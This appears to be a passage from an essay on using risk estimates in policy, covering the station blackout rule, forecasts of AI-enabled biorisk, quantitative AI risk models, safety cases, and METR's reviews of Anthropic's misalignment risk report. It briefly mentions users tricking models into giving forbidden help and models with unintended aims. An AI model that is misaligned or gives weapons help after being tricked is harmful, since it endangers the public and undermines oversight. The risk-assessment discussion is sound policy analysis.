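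The best-documented case is the station blackout rule of 1988. In a station blackout, a plant loses both grid power and its emergency generators. The Reactor Safety Study had found that blackouts could be an important part of the risk at one of the two plants it examined, and generators had often failed in tests. Rubin's *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* made the case for requiring every plant to survive a blackout for a number of hours that depended on its design and location.

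Rubin estimated that the rule would cut the average frequency of core damage from blackouts from 4.2 to 1.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. For 125 reactors with 25 years left to run, that would lower the chance of at least one such accident from 12% to 5%. For 100 reactors, the rule would cost about $61.5 million and spare the public 143,000 person-rems of radiation (a person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). At $1,000 per person-rem, a rate Rubin used, that reduction would be worth $143 million.

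The threshold for this decision follows from Rubin's averages. The cost per reactor was $615,000, and an accident would expose the public to about 2 million person-rems. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the frequency of core damage by at least

$615,000 / ($1,000 × 2 million × 25 years) ≈ 1.2 per 100,000 reactor-years

The expected reduction was 2.6, so the PRA could have overstated the benefit by a factor of two without changing the decision. If it erred in the other direction, as the Reactor Safety Study probably did, the case for the rule was stronger.

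The same arithmetic counts against a more ambitious proposal to give each plant another generator or a cooling system that needed no outside power. This would have cost at least $10 million per plant. To justify that cost, it would have had to prevent 20 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, nearly five times the entire blackout risk at an average plant.

In 2003 the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* compared these forecasts with the results. The calculated frequency of core damage had fallen by 3.2 per 100,000 reactor-years, slightly more than expected. But the rule cost $187 million, three times the forecast, mainly because many plants bought extra power supplies. They apparently did so partly because the extra supplies made the plants easier to run. The revised benefit was 178,000 person-rems of avoided radiation exposure, worth $178 million at Rubin's rate,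 which is slightly less than the cost. The benefits exceed the cost if they also include the avoided costs of clean-up and replacement power, which Rubin had put at $38 million.

The fall in risk was calculated with PRAs, so it can't confirm that the PRAs were right. The generators' record is better evidence. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants had generators with an average reliability below 95%, compared with 3 of 102 afterwards.

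The calculation was favourable, but the NRC still needed more than a decade to overcome the industry's objections, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*.

### Biological risk from AI

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if an estimate changes. To do this, it needs conditional forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected such forecasts in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how much AI would change that likelihood.

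The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that planned to act when AI passed the test, and budgeted for 2030, would have been about five years late.

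The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from tricking models into giving forbidden help and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Because such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If a government values a life at $10 million, the safeguards are worth at least $8.5 billion a year.

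Without help from AI, the whole baseline risk of 0.3% amounts to 300 expected deaths a year, valued at $3 billion, for an epidemic of that minimum size. A safeguard programme costing $5 billion a year would be worth buying in the first case but not in this one, so the government would need to know how much AI helps.

Conditional forecasts are an imperfect guide to this. A person told to assume that AI has matched the virologists may also infer that AI is progressing quickly in general, and raise their estimate for that reason. A world that has passed strict screening laws may also be more careful in other ways, so the safeguards may not account for all of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%.

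A later randomised trial measured AI's help directly, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use language models from mid-2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with language models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively.

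AI passed the written test much earlier than forecasters expected, but it then helped novices much less than the forecasters had predicted. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That small change would affect few decisions. One definition of a large outbreak was $1 trillion in damage. A measure that halved the risk of such a loss would be worth $1.5 billion at 0.3% and $1 billion at 0.2%, so the trial's result matters only for measures that cost between those two amounts. But the value of a trial also depends on the results it might have produced. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 1.3% if half of the AI users succeeded in a repeat of the trial with newer models. The same measure would then be worth $6.5 billion.

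The initial estimate in the second survey was also 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test that respondents to the first survey expected would raise the risk to 1.5%. Different people answered, so the two surveys do not contradict each other. Still, a government relying on the first survey's conditional forecasts should have asked for new estimates once AI passed the test.

### Risk models and risk reports

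AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as how much it can help with a cyberattack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a capability is only a source of risk. They propose estimating the harm itself. For cyberattacks, the model is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

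Suppose 100 groups each make two attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $400 million a year.

Analysts first choose scenarios like this one and estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how an AI with a given benchmark score would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. Murray and colleagues intend the method for the risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They say the code emphasises systematic risk modelling, but acknowledge that there is little data on real harm from AI to check the risk models against.

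A risk estimate is most useful when someone has already decided how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no comparable standard, so a developer that estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000 must still decide for itself whether that is low enough.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for risks with little or no history. The paper notes that an AI system may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Bands are often good enough for a decision. If the threshold is 1 in 5,000, a band of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is precise enough because all of it lies above the threshold. A band of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 contains the threshold, so a better estimate may be worth getting.

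Companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in a seven-part fragment of one. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The remaining 5% of doubt is still large for a catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 1 in 5,000, the chance of disaster if the argument fails must be below 0.4%. They found credible numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying could improve the safety case.

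Published risk reports still describe risk mainly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, as "low". It calls severe misalignment that is pervasive but undetected "very unlikely".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for the testing organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also accepted that the catastrophic risk was low,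 but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Numbers would have made these judgements easier to use. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Readers can't tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Anthropic and METR could also agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 100,000 and the other means 1 in 1,000. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, the $1 billion measure is worth buying if the risk is 1 in 1,000, but not if it is 1 in 100,000.

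However, a number alone would have left out METR's most useful finding, the reason the risk is low. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough, the estimate may be out of date as soon as a more capable model arrives, but it may last longer if the risk is low because the safeguards work. A range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000", with the reason for it and the event that would make it obsolete, would have been more useful to readers than a word or a precise percentage.

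### Choosing without a probability

Some decision theorists would rather look for a choice that turns out tolerably whatever the risk is. In robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find out where it fails, and change it to fail less often or less badly. The method suits problems on which experts disagree deeply, because people can support the same plan for different reasons. People can support the station blackout rule this way, since a plant that can survive for hours without power is better protected against both storms and saboteurs, even though Rubin's risk analysis did not explicitly include sabotage.

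Probabilities matter again when making a plan robust costs money. If a plan fails in 5 of 1,000 simulated futures, and preventing those failures would cost $20 billion, someone has to judge how likely those five futures are. Their share of the simulations can't be used as their probability, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate. The analysts can instead work out how likely the failures would have to be to justify the expense, which is another threshold calculation.

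The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a more formal rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here is the rule applied to the $1 billion measure, if the risk could be either 1 in a million or 1%.

| | Risk is 1 in a million | Risk is 1% |
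|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of doing nothing | $0.01 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected cost with the measure | $1.005 billion | $51 billion |
| Regret from doing nothing | $0 | $49 billion |
| Regret from buying the measure | $0.995 billion | $0 |

The government should buy the measure, because it can then regret at most about $1 billion. It doesn't have to say how likely each column is, but it must decide which columns to include. If the highest risk on the list were 1 in 10,000, the rule would favour doing nothing. It favours buying only when the highest risk reaches about 1 in 2,500, so the government has to judge whether a risk of that size is plausible enough to include. That is often easier than choosing a single probability, but it still requires judging how likely something is.

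### Tiny chances of vast losses

Comparing expected losses can also lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future people from living. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in a trillion then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, so it looks better than one certain to save 1,000 people today. Funders who reasoned this way could choose a project over any hospital because of a speculative claim that it slightly reduces the risk of extinction.

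This worry does not apply to every estimate of a catastrophe. A person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and thinks a measure would halve it, is not relying on a tiny chance. But a large risk does not guarantee that a particular project will have a large effect. One more research grant might change a 1% risk by 1 in a trillion, or by nothing.

Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million, can lead to bad decisions. The chance of dying on a short car journey is well below that, yet wearing a seat belt is still sensible. A thousand separate dangers of 1 in a million each also add up to about 1 in 1,000, so a government that dismissed them one at a time would ignore a substantial risk.

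Limiting the value placed on the loss helps more. If the catastrophe in the first example cost $10,000 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the threshold for the $1 billion measure would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5 million. If the loss were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and the government would have to buy every measure with any chance of helping, at any price. It would also have no way to choose between two measures that work against each other. A limit avoids both problems, although any particular limit is hard to defend.

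The better objection to the 1 in a trillion project is that nobody has evidence for its effect. It could just as easily raise the risk of extinction by 1 in a trillion as lower it, so its expected benefit is zero however many future lives are at stake. Rubin could support the blackout rule with counts of failed generators and records of how long power cuts lasted. People who propose to reduce the risk of extinction can seldom offer evidence that good, but before they multiply by the number of lives, they can at least explain why their project is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it, and by roughly how much.
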